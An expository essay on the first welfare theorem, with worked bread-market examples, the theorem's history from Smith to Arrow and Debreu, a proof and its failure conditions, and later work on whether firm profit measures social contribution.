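# The First Welfare Theorem and Whether Profit-Seeking Serves Consumers

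## What profit, surplus and efficiency mean

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, or first welfare theorem, is a mathematical result about an economy in which nobody is large enough to move prices and everything people care about has a market. Once prices in such an economy have settled so that supply equals demand in every market, no rearrangement of goods or work can make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Defenders of free markets often rest their case on the theorem because the firms in this economy aim only to maximize profit.

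The First Welfare Theorem bears on whether customers gain when a firm acts only to raise its profit. The same question arises when an AI system runs the firm, setting prices and choosing what to sell with profit as its only instruction. Answering it requires exact definitions of profit, surplus and efficiency.

### The terms

Profit here means revenue minus variable cost, the cost that rises with output. A bakery that takes in $700 in a morning and spends $450 on flour, wages and gas has a profit of $250. Rent isn't subtracted, because the bakery owes it whether or not it bakes. Leaving out fixed costs like rent is harmless for most purposes, but it matters where they are very large, as in a natural monopoly, an industry such as a railway that one firm can serve most cheaply. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, recounts Harold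 Hotelling's 1938 argument that a natural monopoly would run a deficit if it charged only the cost of the last unit, and that taxes would have to cover the gap.

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $20 for an umbrella and gets it for $8 has a surplus of $12. Because surplus is measured in dollars rather than happiness, a rich buyer's whim can count for more than a poor buyer's need. Blaug notes that Alfred Marshall, who took the idea from Jules Dupuit and made it part of English economics, could add up surpluses across a market only if most buyers had similar incomes.

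Total surplus is consumer surplus plus profit, minus any harm to others. If an umbrella costs the seller $5 and sells for $8 to a buyer who values it at $20, the seller makes $3 and the buyer gains $12, so the total is $15. At a price of $18 the total would still be $15, but $13 would go to the seller. The sale creates the surplus because the buyer values the umbrella at more than it cost, and the price only determines how the two divide it.

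Price-taking means acting as if one's own choices cannot change market prices. A supermarket shopper does this, as does a farmer who sells a few truckloads of wheat into a world market. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every price-taking buyer and firm makes its best choice and all markets clear. A fish market late in the morning comes close if every stall has sold as much as it wanted at the going price and everyone willing to pay that price has bought fish.

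An arrangement is Pareto efficient when no feasible change makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. If two train passengers each prefer the other's seat, their arrangement is inefficient until they swap. The standard is modest enough that an economy in which one person owns everything can meet it, since any gift to the others would make the owner worse off.

A proxy objective is a measurable goal that people give an optimizer in place of what they want. For example, a school board that wants educated children might pay teachers by exam results. A market metric is a number that comes from a market, such as profit, sales or engagement (for instance, the time users spend on a service). A bakery's owner may want profit for its own sake, but for anyone who cares about the people eating the bread, profit is a proxy, and what matters is how good a proxy it is.

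Profit works as a proxy for welfare when the two are complementary, which here means that a change that raises profit also raises welfare. They are competing when a change that raises profit lowers welfare. Economists usually use "complementary" for goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. Whether profit and welfare are complementary or competing depends on which kind of welfare is meant, because one change can raise total surplus and lower consumer surplus.

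### A worked market

Take the bread market of a town. Let Q be the number of loaves sold in a day, in thousands, and P the price of a loaf in dollars, so that surplus comes out in thousands of dollars a day. Line up the possible sales from the most eager buyer to the least. Willingness to pay starts near $12 and falls steadily:

P = 12 − Q

On the other side stand many small bakeries. Their marginal cost, the cost of baking one more loaf, starts at $2 for the industry as a whole and rises as they turn to slower ovens and overtime:

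marginal cost = 2 + Q

Each bakery takes the price as given and keeps baking as long as the next loaf costs less than it will fetch. Output therefore grows until marginal cost equals the price. Buyers for their part keep buying until the last loaf is worth just what it costs them. Both conditions hold at once only where

12 − Q = 2 + Q, so 2Q = 10, Q = 5 and P = 7.

The keenest buyer gains almost $5 on a loaf and the last buyer gains nothing, with a straight line between them. Consumer surplus is the triangle under that line, ½ × 5 × (12 − 7) = 12.5. Revenue is 7 × 5 = 35. Marginal cost climbs from 2 to 7 over the five thousand loaves and so averages 4.5, which makes variable cost 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 and profit 35 − 22.5 = 12.5. The even split is an accident of the numbers, since the two lines happen to be equally steep. Total surplus is 25, and no other quantity yields as much:

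| Loaves (thousands) | Value of the last loaf | Cost of the last loaf | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 24 |

If the bakeries stopped at four thousand loaves, some buyer would still pay nearly $8 for another loaf that costs little more than $6 to bake, and any price in between would leave both the buyer and the bakery better off. At six thousand, the last loaf takes $8 worth of flour and labor to make, but its buyer values it at $6.

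Suppose the bakeries all raise their profit by adopting a method that cuts marginal cost by $2, from 2 + Q to Q. The new equilibrium is at Q = 6 and P = 6, and profit and consumer surplus both rise from 12.5 to 18. The first small bakery to adopt the method keeps the saving, and its customers gain nothing because the price stays at $7. Customers gain when the other bakeries follow and the extra bread pushes the price down.

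Suppose instead that costs stay as they were and a hotel chain from outside the town offers to buy any amount of bread at $8. The price rises to $8, and the bakeries now bake six thousand loaves, of which the townspeople buy four thousand and the hotels buy two thousand. Profit rises from 12.5 to 18, as before, but the townspeople's consumer surplus falls from 12.5 to ½ × 4 × (12 − 8) = 8. The hotels gain no surplus because $8 is the most they were willing to pay, so total surplus rises from 25 to 26. This rise in profit is complementary with total surplus but competing with the townspeople's surplus.

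Nobody in this second case has cheated or colluded, and every bakery is still a price-taker. So even in a market without defects, a firm's existing customers do not necessarily gain when its profit rises. But the bakeries have gained 5.5 and the townspeople have lost 4.5, so the bakeries could compensate the townspeople in full and keep 1. John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor made this test of possible compensation a standard tool in 1939. The test does not require actual payment, and the bakeries here pay the townspeople nothing.

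### How the invisible hand became a theorem

Textbooks usually trace the first welfare theorem to a passage in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter on import restrictions. Smith argues that a merchant who can earn about the same profit at home as abroad will keep his capital at home, where he can watch it and knows the law. He argues further that the merchant will put his capital where it produces the most value, because his profit grows with that value. A society's revenue is the exchangeable value of everything it produces, so each merchant, seeking only his own security and gain, helps to make that revenue as large as possible. Smith writes that an "invisible hand" leads the merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

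Smith hedges the claim more than its reputation suggests. He writes that a man pursuing his own interest "frequently" promotes society's, and his practical conclusion is only that governments should not give domestic producers a monopoly of the home market. He observes that good wine made from Scottish hothouse grapes would cost about thirty times as much as good wine from abroad. He also measures success by exchangeable value rather than surplus. In the bread market, the day's output has an exchangeable value of 35, but the people who ate it would have been willing to pay 47.5. His measure leaves out the difference, which is the consumer surplus.

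Blaug goes further and calls the attribution "a historical travesty". The theorem assumes that firms take prices as given, an idea Augustin Cournot introduced only in 1838. Smith understood competition as rivalry, by price or any other means, and admired commercial society for its growth. He used the phrase "invisible hand" once in *The Wealth of Nations*, and the concept of efficiency does not appear there. Blaug seems right about the theorem but a little hard on the textbooks, since he grants that Smith's claim about the greatest possible value is almost the first welfare theorem.

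Smith also did not think that profit-seekers could be trusted to serve the public. In *Smith on the Conspiracies of Tradesmen* (2008), Harper's reprinted his best-known remark on the subject, that when people of the same trade meet, the talk ends in "a conspiracy against the public, or in some contrivance to raise prices". He thought no law could prevent such meetings without violating liberty, and asked only that the law not encourage them. In another passage, which the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) quotes at length, he distinguishes two ways for dealers to raise their profits. They can widen the market, which may often suit the public well enough, or narrow the competition, which always works against the public and lets them levy "an absurd tax upon the rest of their fellow-citizens". Smith was therefore already distinguishing complementary from competing ways of making money,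 in a book that is supposed to prove the distinction unnecessary.

Economists could not prove a theorem without a standard for the good of society as a whole. Jeremy Bentham had proposed adding up everyone's happiness, but nobody knew how to compare one person's with another's. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Léon Walras, who first described an economy as a system of markets clearing together, thought that markets left alone would rarely reach the social optimum and that taxes and redistribution had to come first. In 1906, Vilfredo Pareto avoided comparing people's happiness by asking only whether a change could help someone and hurt no one. He claimed that no such change remains under perfect competition. Knut Wicksell found this almost self-evident, because people who could still gain from a trade would already have made it. Pareto did not, and supported the claim with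 32 pages of mathematics in an appendix.

Pareto's associate Enrico Barone added production to the analysis. He showed that, at given prices, competition maximizes the money value of what an economy produces, but he did not argue that those prices were the right ones. Although the result is now closely tied to free markets, both men also applied their reasoning to socialism. HET Website credits them with opening the long dispute over whether a planned economy could be efficient. Pareto advised a collectivist state to settle the distribution of goods first and then let exchange follow the rules of free competition.

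In 1934 Abba Lerner reduced efficiency to two conditions. Price must equal marginal cost, as it does at $7 in the bread market, and output must be as large as that rule allows. He did not explain why a free market would meet these conditions. Oskar Lange, who like Lerner hoped to run a socialist economy using prices, restated Lerner's geometry in algebra and set out the two theorems that textbooks still teach. The second is the converse of the first. Under stronger conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome it prefers by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

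These arguments used calculus, so they had to assume smooth curves and people who consume at least a little of every good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu removed both assumptions in 1951, reaching the same theorem independently, according to HET Website's profile of Arrow. Arrow wanted a proof that covered people who buy none of some goods, and Debreu wanted one that allowed for preferences with kinks. Both proved the theorem by comparing what different bundles of goods cost at market prices, and modern proofs use the same method.

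Economists still disagree about what the first welfare theorem shows. A textbook on applied welfare economics that Blaug quotes calls it "probably the single most powerful result in the theory of market economies". Blaug regards it as a truth about economic models, not about the real world. He complains that a standard graduate textbook of almost a thousand pages never explains how to find out whether the theorem's conditions hold.

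The theorem's conditions can fail in the bread market in four ways. Smoke from the ovens may harm neighbors who buy no bread. This is an externality, an effect on someone outside the exchange that no price reflects. The bakeries may use up an unpriced good, something people value but nobody buys or sells, such as the privacy customers lose when they order through a loyalty app. The flour may be worse than buyers can tell when they pay, which is a problem of hidden quality. Finally, the bakeries may have market power, which lets them hold the price above marginal cost instead of taking it as given. In each case, a bakery can raise its profit in a way that reduces total surplus.

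## What the first welfare theorem says and how it is proved

The first welfare theorem covers all the markets in an economy at once, rather than a single market like the one for bread. It relies only on how each person ranks the things they might have, so it doesn't need to measure gains in dollars, as the bread example did.

*First Welfare Theorem* (Powell 2006) gives the standard version. Each consumer starts with an endowment, which is what they own before any trade, such as land, tools or the hours in their day. Each firm has a set of production plans it could carry out, each listing inputs and outputs. Consumers own the firms, and their shares in each firm add up to one. A consumer's wealth is the value of their endowment at market prices plus their share of the firms' profits, so all profit becomes consumers' income.

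An allocation assigns a bundle of goods to each consumer and a plan to each firm. It is feasible if what people consume equals what they started with plus what firms produce, minus what firms use. In a competitive equilibrium, the allocation is feasible, every consumer has a bundle they rank at least as high as any other they can afford, and no firm could earn more at the going prices by choosing another plan. In *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum*, a reprint of a 1954 paper, Debreu (2013) words the consumer's condition slightly differently, requiring that nobody can make himself better off without spending more.

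One further assumption concerns preferences. They are locally nonsatiated if, for any bundle, there is another bundle as close to it as you like that the consumer prefers. This is weaker than assuming that people always want more of everything. A diner who has had enough soup meets the condition if he would still enjoy another sip of wine. The theorem is then:

*If every consumer's preferences are locally nonsatiated, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.*

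*Market Failure* summarizes the theorem with three conditions: there are enough markets, everyone behaves competitively, and an equilibrium exists. The definitions above already include the first two, since everything people rank has a price and everyone takes that price as given.

### An economy of two people

Ann and Ben each have 24 hours a day to divide between work and free time. The only firm is a bakery that Ann owns. It turns L hours of labor into 8√L loaves, so each extra hour adds less bread than the one before. Both people rank days by multiplying loaves by free hours, so they each spend half their wealth on bread and half on free time. The price of a free hour is the wage they give up by not working.

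The economy is in equilibrium when an hour of work and a loaf each cost $1. At those prices the bakery makes its largest profit, $16, by hiring 16 hours of work and baking 32 loaves. Ben has $24 of time, and he buys 12 loaves and keeps 12 hours free. Ann has $24 of time and $16 of profit, and she buys 20 loaves and keeps 20 hours free. Together they eat the 32 loaves and work the 16 hours, so both markets clear.

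### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another feasible allocation, the rival, leaves at least one person better off than in the equilibrium and nobody worse off. Let p be the list of equilibrium prices, xᵢ the equilibrium bundle of consumer i, yⱼ the equilibrium plan of firm j, and eᵢ the endowment of consumer i. Primes mark the bundles and plans in the rival allocation, and p·x is what a bundle x costs at these prices.

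Start with spending. Anyone who prefers their rival bundle could not have afforded it in equilibrium, or they would have bought it, so it costs more than what they did buy. For a person who is merely no worse off, the rival bundle must cost at least as much. If it cost less, they would have had money to spare, and by local nonsatiation they could have afforded some slightly different bundle that they liked better than the rival one, and therefore better than the one they bought. Adding up over all consumers gives

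Σ p·x′ᵢ > Σ p·xᵢ

Powell's notes skip a step in concluding that a consumer would have chosen the cheaper bundle if it had been within budget. Someone who is indifferent between two bundles may pick the more expensive one, unless preferences are locally nonsatiated.

Next come the firms. At the equilibrium prices, each firm already earns as much as any of its plans would bring in, including the plan it has in the rival allocation:

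Σ p·yⱼ ≥ Σ p·y′ⱼ

The proof uses profit maximization only in this line. Powell also proves the theorem for an economy in which people only swap what they already own, and that proof doesn't have the line because the economy has no firms. *Theory Arrow_Debreu_Model*, a version of the same setting written for the proof-checking program Isabelle, has a separate definition for profit maximization, with a comment that a production economy needs one.

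What remains is bookkeeping. Because the rival allocation is feasible, the goods people consume in it are their endowments plus the firms' net output, and the same is true of the equilibrium. So

Σ p·x′ᵢ = Σ p·eᵢ + Σ p·y′ⱼ ≤ Σ p·eᵢ + Σ p·yⱼ = Σ p·xᵢ

The rival bundles together cost no more than the equilibrium bundles, but the comparison of spending showed that they cost strictly more. These cannot both be true, so there is no such rival.

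In Ann and Ben's economy, any day that Ann likes as much as her equilibrium day costs at least $40, and any day that Ben prefers to his costs more than $24. Helping Ben without hurting Ann would therefore take more than $64 worth of bread and free time, and no plan open to the bakery yields that much:

| Hours hired | Loaves | Bakery's profit | Free hours | Value of loaves and free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
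| 9 | 24 | $15 | 39 | $63 |
| 16 | 32 | $16 | 32 | $64 |
| 25 | 40 | $15 | 23 | $63 |

The last column always equals the bakery's profit plus $48, the value of the two endowments. So when the bakery maximizes profit at these prices, it also maximizes the value of everything there is to consume.

Now suppose Ann's manager cares about the size of the bakery and hires 25 hours of labor whatever the prices. With the wage still at $1, markets clear when a loaf costs 57.5 cents. The bakery loses $2 a day, which Ann covers from her wages. She ends up with 11 free hours and about 19 loaves, and Ben with 12 free hours and about 21 loaves. This is inefficient because both would prefer to have 16 free hours and 16 loaves each, which they could have if the bakery cut back to 16 hours of labor and they split the bread and free time equally.

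Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, calls the proof "the most important argument in all of neoclassical economic theory". He says a talk on housing by Franco Modigliani led Arrow to it. During the talk, Arrow realized that most people consume nothing of most goods, since they live in one kind of house and not in a bit of each, a case the calculus proofs did not cover.

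### What each assumption contributes

The comparison of profits fails without price-taking because it ranks a firm's plans at one fixed list of prices. A small bakery chooses its output that way, but a large one knows that extra loaves will push the price down, so it bakes fewer. At the price it ends up charging, a larger output would yield more profit than its actual output. The comparison of spending fails similarly when a buyer is big enough to keep prices low by holding back purchases, because he does not buy a bundle he prefers and could afford at the going price.

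If something people value has no price, a better bundle doesn't have to cost more. Suppose Ben values quiet, which nobody sells. A day with the same bread and free time but more quiet is better for him and costs the same, so the proof's comparison of spending fails.

The theorem requires a price for every good, and the model that Arrow and Debreu built defines goods narrowly. Apples today and apples next year are different goods with different prices, and so are apples in two different cities. In 1953 Arrow also treated an apple in New York as a different good depending on how much it is snowing in Paris. This let him handle risk with the same mathematics, but it means that complete markets must include a market for delivery of each good in every possible state of the world. Real economies have only a few such markets, mainly in insurance and finance. Geanakoplos reports that when some are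 missing, the equilibrium is typically inefficient. Even without adding the missing markets, everyone could have been better off if people had traded the existing securities differently. This is true even though traders in these models correctly foresee what prices will be in each state.

The comparison of spending also relies on people buying the best bundle they can afford, and they may not do so if they cannot tell what they are buying. If Ben buys bread made with bad flour because it looks like any other loaf, he may have been able to afford a better one. The proof also requires that the ranking he shops by is the same one later used to judge whether he is better off. If an advertisement changes his ranking in between, the same allocation can be efficient by his new preferences and inefficient by his old ones, and the theorem does not establish which to use.

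The proof needs local nonsatiation because a consumer may already have all she wants. Suppose Ann is content with any day that has at least 10 loaves and 10 free hours. She may still take her 20 of each, since she can afford them and is indifferent. The prices still clear both markets, yet giving Ben five of her loaves would help him without making her worse off. The proof fails because it requires any bundle Ann likes as much as her own to cost at least as much, and she is just as happy with a $20 bundle as with her $40 one. Even without local nonsatiation, no feasible allocation is strictly better for every consumer, which is the version of the theorem Geanakoplos states.

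The proof adds up the value of everything in the economy, so that total must also be finite. Powell allows for infinitely many consumers, which is too broad because the theorem can fail when the generations never end. Each young generation could give some of its bread to the old and receive as much from the next generation when it is old itself. The first old generation gains, and there is no last generation that gives without receiving, so an equilibrium without these gifts can be inefficient.

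If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, but the outcome may still be efficient. *Tabarrok Corrects Rodrik (and a Lot of Textbooks)*, a blog post, correctly makes this point against the many textbooks that claim efficiency *requires* perfect competition, perfect information and the absence of externalities. For example, a missing market does no harm if nobody would have traded in it. But the results on missing markets suggest that such cases are exceptional, and *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (1991) reviews a theorem by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz with the same implication for economies with incomplete markets and imperfect information. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, describes the competitive model as a theoretical ideal that may approximate reality. How closely it does so has to be argued separately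 for each market.

### Whether there is an equilibrium

Textbooks often list convexity among the conditions for the welfare theorems. Preferences are convex if a person who is indifferent between two bundles likes any mixture of them at least as much. Someone who would be equally happy in a city flat or a country cottage, but would hate to split the year between them, does not have convex preferences. Production is convex if a firm that can carry out either of two plans can also carry out any weighted average of them, which a firm with large set-up costs usually cannot do.

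The proof above never averages two bundles or two plans, so it doesn't need convexity, unlike the older calculus proofs. Oskar Lange's, for example, showed only that a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction was flat at the equilibrium, and he needed convex preferences to conclude that the sum was at a maximum there.

Convexity matters for proving that an equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu proved existence in 1954, as did Lionel McKenzie separately. Roughly, the proof takes a rule that raises the price of any good in short supply and shows that the rule must leave some list of prices unchanged. This step uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires that supply and demand not jump over intermediate quantities as prices change, and convexity rules out such jumps.

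Suppose a bakery needs ten hours of labor to heat its oven and one more hour to bake each loaf. If a loaf sells for an hour's wage or less, the bakery can never recover the ten hours, so it bakes nothing. If a loaf sells for even slightly more, a price-taking bakery can always increase its profit by baking more, so it wants to bake without limit. If the town wants thirty loaves, no price will lead the bakery to supply thirty. This economy therefore has no competitive equilibrium, and the theorem, though still true, has nothing to apply to.

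Even when an equilibrium exists, prices may not reach it. Walras thought they would, with each price rising when buyers wanted more than was for sale and falling when they wanted less. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz realized early on that this process could not be shown to converge in general, although from 1958 they proved that it does in several important kinds of economy. The theorem applies only at equilibrium, so it guarantees nothing while prices are still adjusting.

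### Fairness and welfare

The proof doesn't use the ownership shares, which determine who is rich, or any other fact about where people's wealth came from. Suppose Ben begins every day owing Ann $22, with the wage still at $1 an hour. Markets now clear when a loaf costs about $1.20. Ben works 23 hours and gets one free hour and less than a loaf of bread. Ann does not work and eats more than 37 loaves. This allocation is still efficient, even though nobody could live as Ben does.

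The usual reply is that society can choose a fairer starting point and then let people trade in the market, as the second welfare theorem allows. In this case, forgiving Ben's debt would create that starting point. In a real economy, a government would need to know how much each person could earn. It can observe only what they actually earn, so it has to tax that, which also changes how much they work. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* concludes from limits of this kind that questions of equity and efficiency cannot be separated.

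In the theorem, "better off" means only that a person has something they rank higher. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describe the standard defense of this definition as a challenge: if individuals are not the best judges of their own needs, who is? This is a good objection to a government that wants to choose people's groceries, but it does less to show that satisfying preferences makes people's lives go well. An efficient economy will supply a heavy gambler with all the betting he is willing to pay for, and one can think he misjudges his own interests without knowing who would judge them better.

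### Higher profit and happier consumers

The theorem compares an equilibrium with the other allocations feasible in the same economy. It does not compare equilibria with different profits, so it does not imply that consumers are happier where profit is higher. In the bread market, the outcome was efficient both before and after the hotels arrived, even though profit rose and the townspeople were worse off.

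Even a change from ignoring profit to maximizing it can hurt a firm's customers. If Ann replaces the manager who hired 25 hours with one who maximizes profit, the bakery goes from losing $2 a day to making $16, and the allocation becomes efficient. Ben still has 12 free hours, but he now eats 12 loaves instead of about 21. Ann's free time rises from 11 hours to 20, and she eats slightly more bread. The theorem guarantees only that no further change can help one of them without hurting the other, not that Ben gains from the new manager.

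An economy can also be efficient without any profit. Geanakoplos notes that firms trying to raise their profits can compete so hard that they drive profits to zero. This is an example of unintended consequences, which Arrow considered the most important idea in the social sciences. Suppose the bakery could bake two loaves for every hour of labor, however many hours it hired. At 16 hours it would bake the same 32 loaves as before. In equilibrium a loaf would cost half an hour's wage and the bakery would make no profit. Ben would have his 12 free hours and 24 loaves, twice the bread he gets when the bakery makes $16.

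## When a firm's gain in profit equals the gain to everyone

When one small firm makes a small change to what it buys and sells, at prices it cannot affect, the rise in its profit equals the rise in total surplus. This is because buyers and suppliers have already adjusted to the prices they face. The equality is the best reason for using profit as a proxy for welfare, but higher profit across an economy need not leave consumers better off.

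### A batch of ten loaves

Suppose the bread market is in equilibrium, with 5,000 loaves sold a day at $7 each. A baker repairs an old oven and can now bake ten more loaves a day by spending $40 on two hours of labor and $20 on flour and gas. Each extra loaf costs her $6 and sells for $7, so her profit rises by $10 a day.

Each loaf also adds $1 to total surplus. Townspeople buy bread until one more loaf is worth $7 to them, so ten more are worth $70. A worker who can choose her hours works until another free hour is worth the $20 she could earn in it, so the two hours are worth $40 to her. The miller and the gas company could have sold their goods elsewhere for the same $20. Other people get bread worth $70 to them and give up time and materials worth $60. They pay the baker $70 and receive $60 from her, so they neither gain nor lose, and the baker gets the whole $10 gain.

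The same reasoning applies to any small change in the firm's plan. Let y be the plan, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, and let p be the list of prices. Changing the plan by Δy changes profit by p·Δy. Other people value one more unit of each output at its price, and they give up something worth an input's price when the firm uses one more unit of it. So p·Δy is also the most that other people, taken together, would pay for the change.

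Ten more loaves do lower the price, by about half a cent. Customers across the town save that half cent on all five thousand loaves, or about $25 a day, which is more than the baker makes. The other bakeries lose almost exactly as much, so the two amounts cancel in the total. The baker's $10 is therefore a good measure of the gain to everyone taken together, but not of the gain to bread buyers or the loss to her rivals.

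The equality counts a purchase as a gain whether or not it is good for the buyer, as with the heavy gambler's bets. The blog post *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* gives the example of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller that doctors kept prescribing despite evidence of its risks.

### Full appropriation

In *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, Louis Makowski and Joseph Ostroy (1992) extend the argument from a small change to a whole firm. They compare a firm's profit with its social contribution, which is the amount everyone together would lose if the firm did not exist.

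In the bread market, suppose that the ovens belong to some number of equal-sized bakeries, that every bakery takes the price as given, and that one of them closes:

| Number of bakeries | Daily profit of each | Fall in total surplus if one closes | Profit as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | $25,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $6,250 | $8,333 | 75% |
| 10 | $1,250 | $1,316 | 95% |
| 100 | $125 | $125.63 | 99.5% |

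Total output is efficient in every row, because all the bakeries take the price as given. But a bakery's profit is close to its contribution only when there are many bakeries. If one of a hundred closes, its customers can buy almost the same bread at almost the same price from the others, so the town loses little more than the profit. If the only bakery closes, the townspeople also lose all their consumer surplus. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid camera. If each camera cost the same to make and Land had acted as a price-taker, he would have made no profit, however much people valued the cameras.

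Buyers in a large market also receive what they contribute. Someone who would pay up to $12 for a loaf and gets it for $7 has a surplus of $5. Without him, the loaf would go to somebody who values it at $7, or the bakery would save the $7 it costs to bake. Either way, his presence adds $5 to the total surplus.

Makowski and Ostroy's *Appropriation and Efficiency* (1995) rebuilds the first welfare theorem on full appropriation, the condition that each party's reward equals its contribution. The standard theorem assumes that nobody can set a price or bring a new good to market, but their version allows both. If an entrepreneur can launch only one of two products and would receive the full social benefit of either, they will pick the one that benefits society more.

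Efficiency then needs a second condition, called noncomplementarity, which rules out failures to coordinate on which goods to produce. Suppose nobody makes electric cars because there are no charging stations, and nobody builds charging stations because there are no electric cars. Each investor correctly expects to earn nothing by going first. Full appropriation doesn't solve this, because a charging station contributes nothing without electric cars.

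Full appropriation also gives people a reason to behave as price-takers. In Oskar Lange's proposed socialist economy, a planning board would announce prices and tell managers to treat them as fixed. In theory, this produces an efficient outcome even where a manager runs the only plant in an industry. Makowski and Ostroy object that the managers have no incentive to follow the instruction. Managers have little reason to look for the best plan unless their pay depends on the plant's results, and then they could do better by restricting output. In a market where everyone receives the full value of their contribution, nobody can gain by holding back goods or misreporting what they want.

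Economists have tried to design payment rules with the same property for cases in which markets work badly. William Vickrey found one in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended it. The rule pays people according to their contributions, but it usually needs outside money. If the town had only one bakery and one buyer, such as a school, neither could trade without the other. Each would therefore contribute the whole $25,000 surplus, and paying both in full would take $50,000, twice the surplus. With many bakeries and many buyers, the contributions add up to the total surplus. Makowski and Ostroy showed that perfect competition is the only arrangement of this type that balances its budget and that everyone would join voluntarily.

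This does not mean that owners deserve their profits. In a later paper, *Competitive Appropriation with Special Reference to Know-how* (2013), Makowski and Ostroy point out that the standard theory assigns people shares in firms without requiring them to have contributed to what the firms can do. If Ben had owned Ann's bakery, he would have received its profit of $16 a day, even though the bakery's contribution would have been the same.

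### Serving everyone by maximizing profit

A firm that is too large to be a price-taker can still choose to act like one. Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2022), in *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare*, ask how a firm should behave if it wants to maximize the joint value to its customers, suppliers and owners, counting workers among the suppliers. Customers gain their consumer surplus, and suppliers gain the difference between what they received and the least they would have accepted. When these gains are added to profit, every payment appears once as a cost and once as income, so the payments cancel. What remains is

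*total contribution = customers' willingness to pay − suppliers' willingness to accept − harm to others*

The firm cannot observe most of this, since customers rarely reveal the most they would pay, but Fleurbaey and Ponthière prove that it doesn't need to. If its customers and suppliers take prices as given, the firm maximizes its total contribution by choosing the quantities that maximize profit, treating current prices as fixed and subtracting a charge for any harm. The proof generalizes the argument about ten loaves. At the best plan for society, the ratio at which the firm can turn one good into another must match the ratio at which other people value them, and prices already show that ratio. The proof assumes that if no small change can improve a plan, it is the best plan overall, which can be false when economies of scale are large.

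Suppose one company owns all the town's ovens and bakes three thousand loaves a day, which sell at $9 each. The last loaf costs $5 to bake, so another would earn $4 at the current price. Following the rule, the company bakes more, cuts the price enough to sell the extra bread, and checks again. It stops at five thousand loaves and a price of $7. Total surplus has risen from $21,000 to $25,000 a day, without anyone having to estimate it. But the company's profit has fallen from $16,500 to $12,500 a day, because the price cuts apply to all its bread. Each step looked profitable only because the company calculated its gain as if the price were fixed.

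Considering only some of the affected parties is not enough to maximize joint value. Fleurbaey and Ponthière illustrate this with a firm that makes one product from one input and can influence the price of both. Solving their example gives an output of 0.39 for a firm that maximizes profit, 0.42 for one that serves its owners and workers, and 0.50 for a customers' cooperative that ignores its suppliers' surplus. Joint value is greatest at an output of 0.59. A nonprofit that produces as much as it can without making a loss exceeds this, producing 0.68.

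The rule also fails when someone cannot sell as much as they want at the going price, and unemployment is the main example. Suppose the baker with the repaired oven hires an unemployed person who would have accepted $8 an hour. She pays $40 for two hours of work that the person would have done for $16. The gain to everyone is $34, with $10 going to the baker and $24 to the worker. If a higher flour price turned her $10 profit into a $5 loss, she would drop the batch, although it would still add $19 to total surplus.

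Fleurbaey and Ponthière measure a firm's contribution differently from Makowski and Ostroy. When the town has a hundred bakeries, each bakery's customers get a surplus of $125 from its bread. Fleurbaey and Ponthière would add this to the bakery's profit and credit it with $250. Makowski and Ostroy would credit it with about $125, because the customers could shop elsewhere. The choice of measure doesn't affect how many loaves a bakery should bake, but Makowski and Ostroy's is the right one for deciding whether the bakery should exist.

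### Large changes and new products

Prices show what people would pay for a little more of something, but they are a poor guide to the value of a lot more of it, or of something entirely new.

Suppose a factory opens in the town and bakes two thousand loaves a day at a cost of $5 each. The price of bread falls from $7 to $6, so the factory makes a profit of $2,000 a day. Consumer surplus rises by $5,500 and the old bakeries' profit falls by $4,500, so the total gain is $3,000. Valuing the factory's bread at the old price would put the gain at $4,000, and valuing it at the new price would put it at $2,000, which is what the owners receive. If the loaves cost $6.25 each, the factory would still raise total surplus by $500 a day, but it would lose $500 a day and nobody would build it. Effects on other people through prices nearly canceled out for ten loaves, but they don't for two thousand.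 Makowski and Ostroy list such effects among the important potential sources of market failure.

The gap grows when rivals can copy an innovation. In the earlier example of a baking method that cuts marginal cost by $2, total surplus rose by $11,000 a day once every bakery adopted it. If one of a hundred bakeries had invented the method and the others had copied it freely, the inventor's profit would have risen from $125 to $180 a day, an increase equal to half a percent of the total gain.

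William Nordhaus estimated the corresponding share for the United States in a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what firms earn by keeping some of the returns from their innovations. Nordhaus treated innovation as a fall in costs, so profit margins would widen as productivity grew if innovators kept the savings, and prices would fall if competition passed them on. Using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the gain, and he judged that this profit faded by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. By this estimate, they kept about 2.2 percent of an innovation's value to society over its life. His revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), adds estimates for major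 industries and still finds that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

The estimate depends on how much productivity growth comes from deliberate innovation and on how fast profits fade, both of which are hard to observe. But the true share could be several times larger and profit would still be a poor measure of what innovators contribute. Consumers received nearly all the benefit of innovations that firms made for profit, on Nordhaus's figures, so the small share doesn't show that profit-seeking served them badly. The loss comes from projects that firms turned down because they would have kept too little of the benefit.

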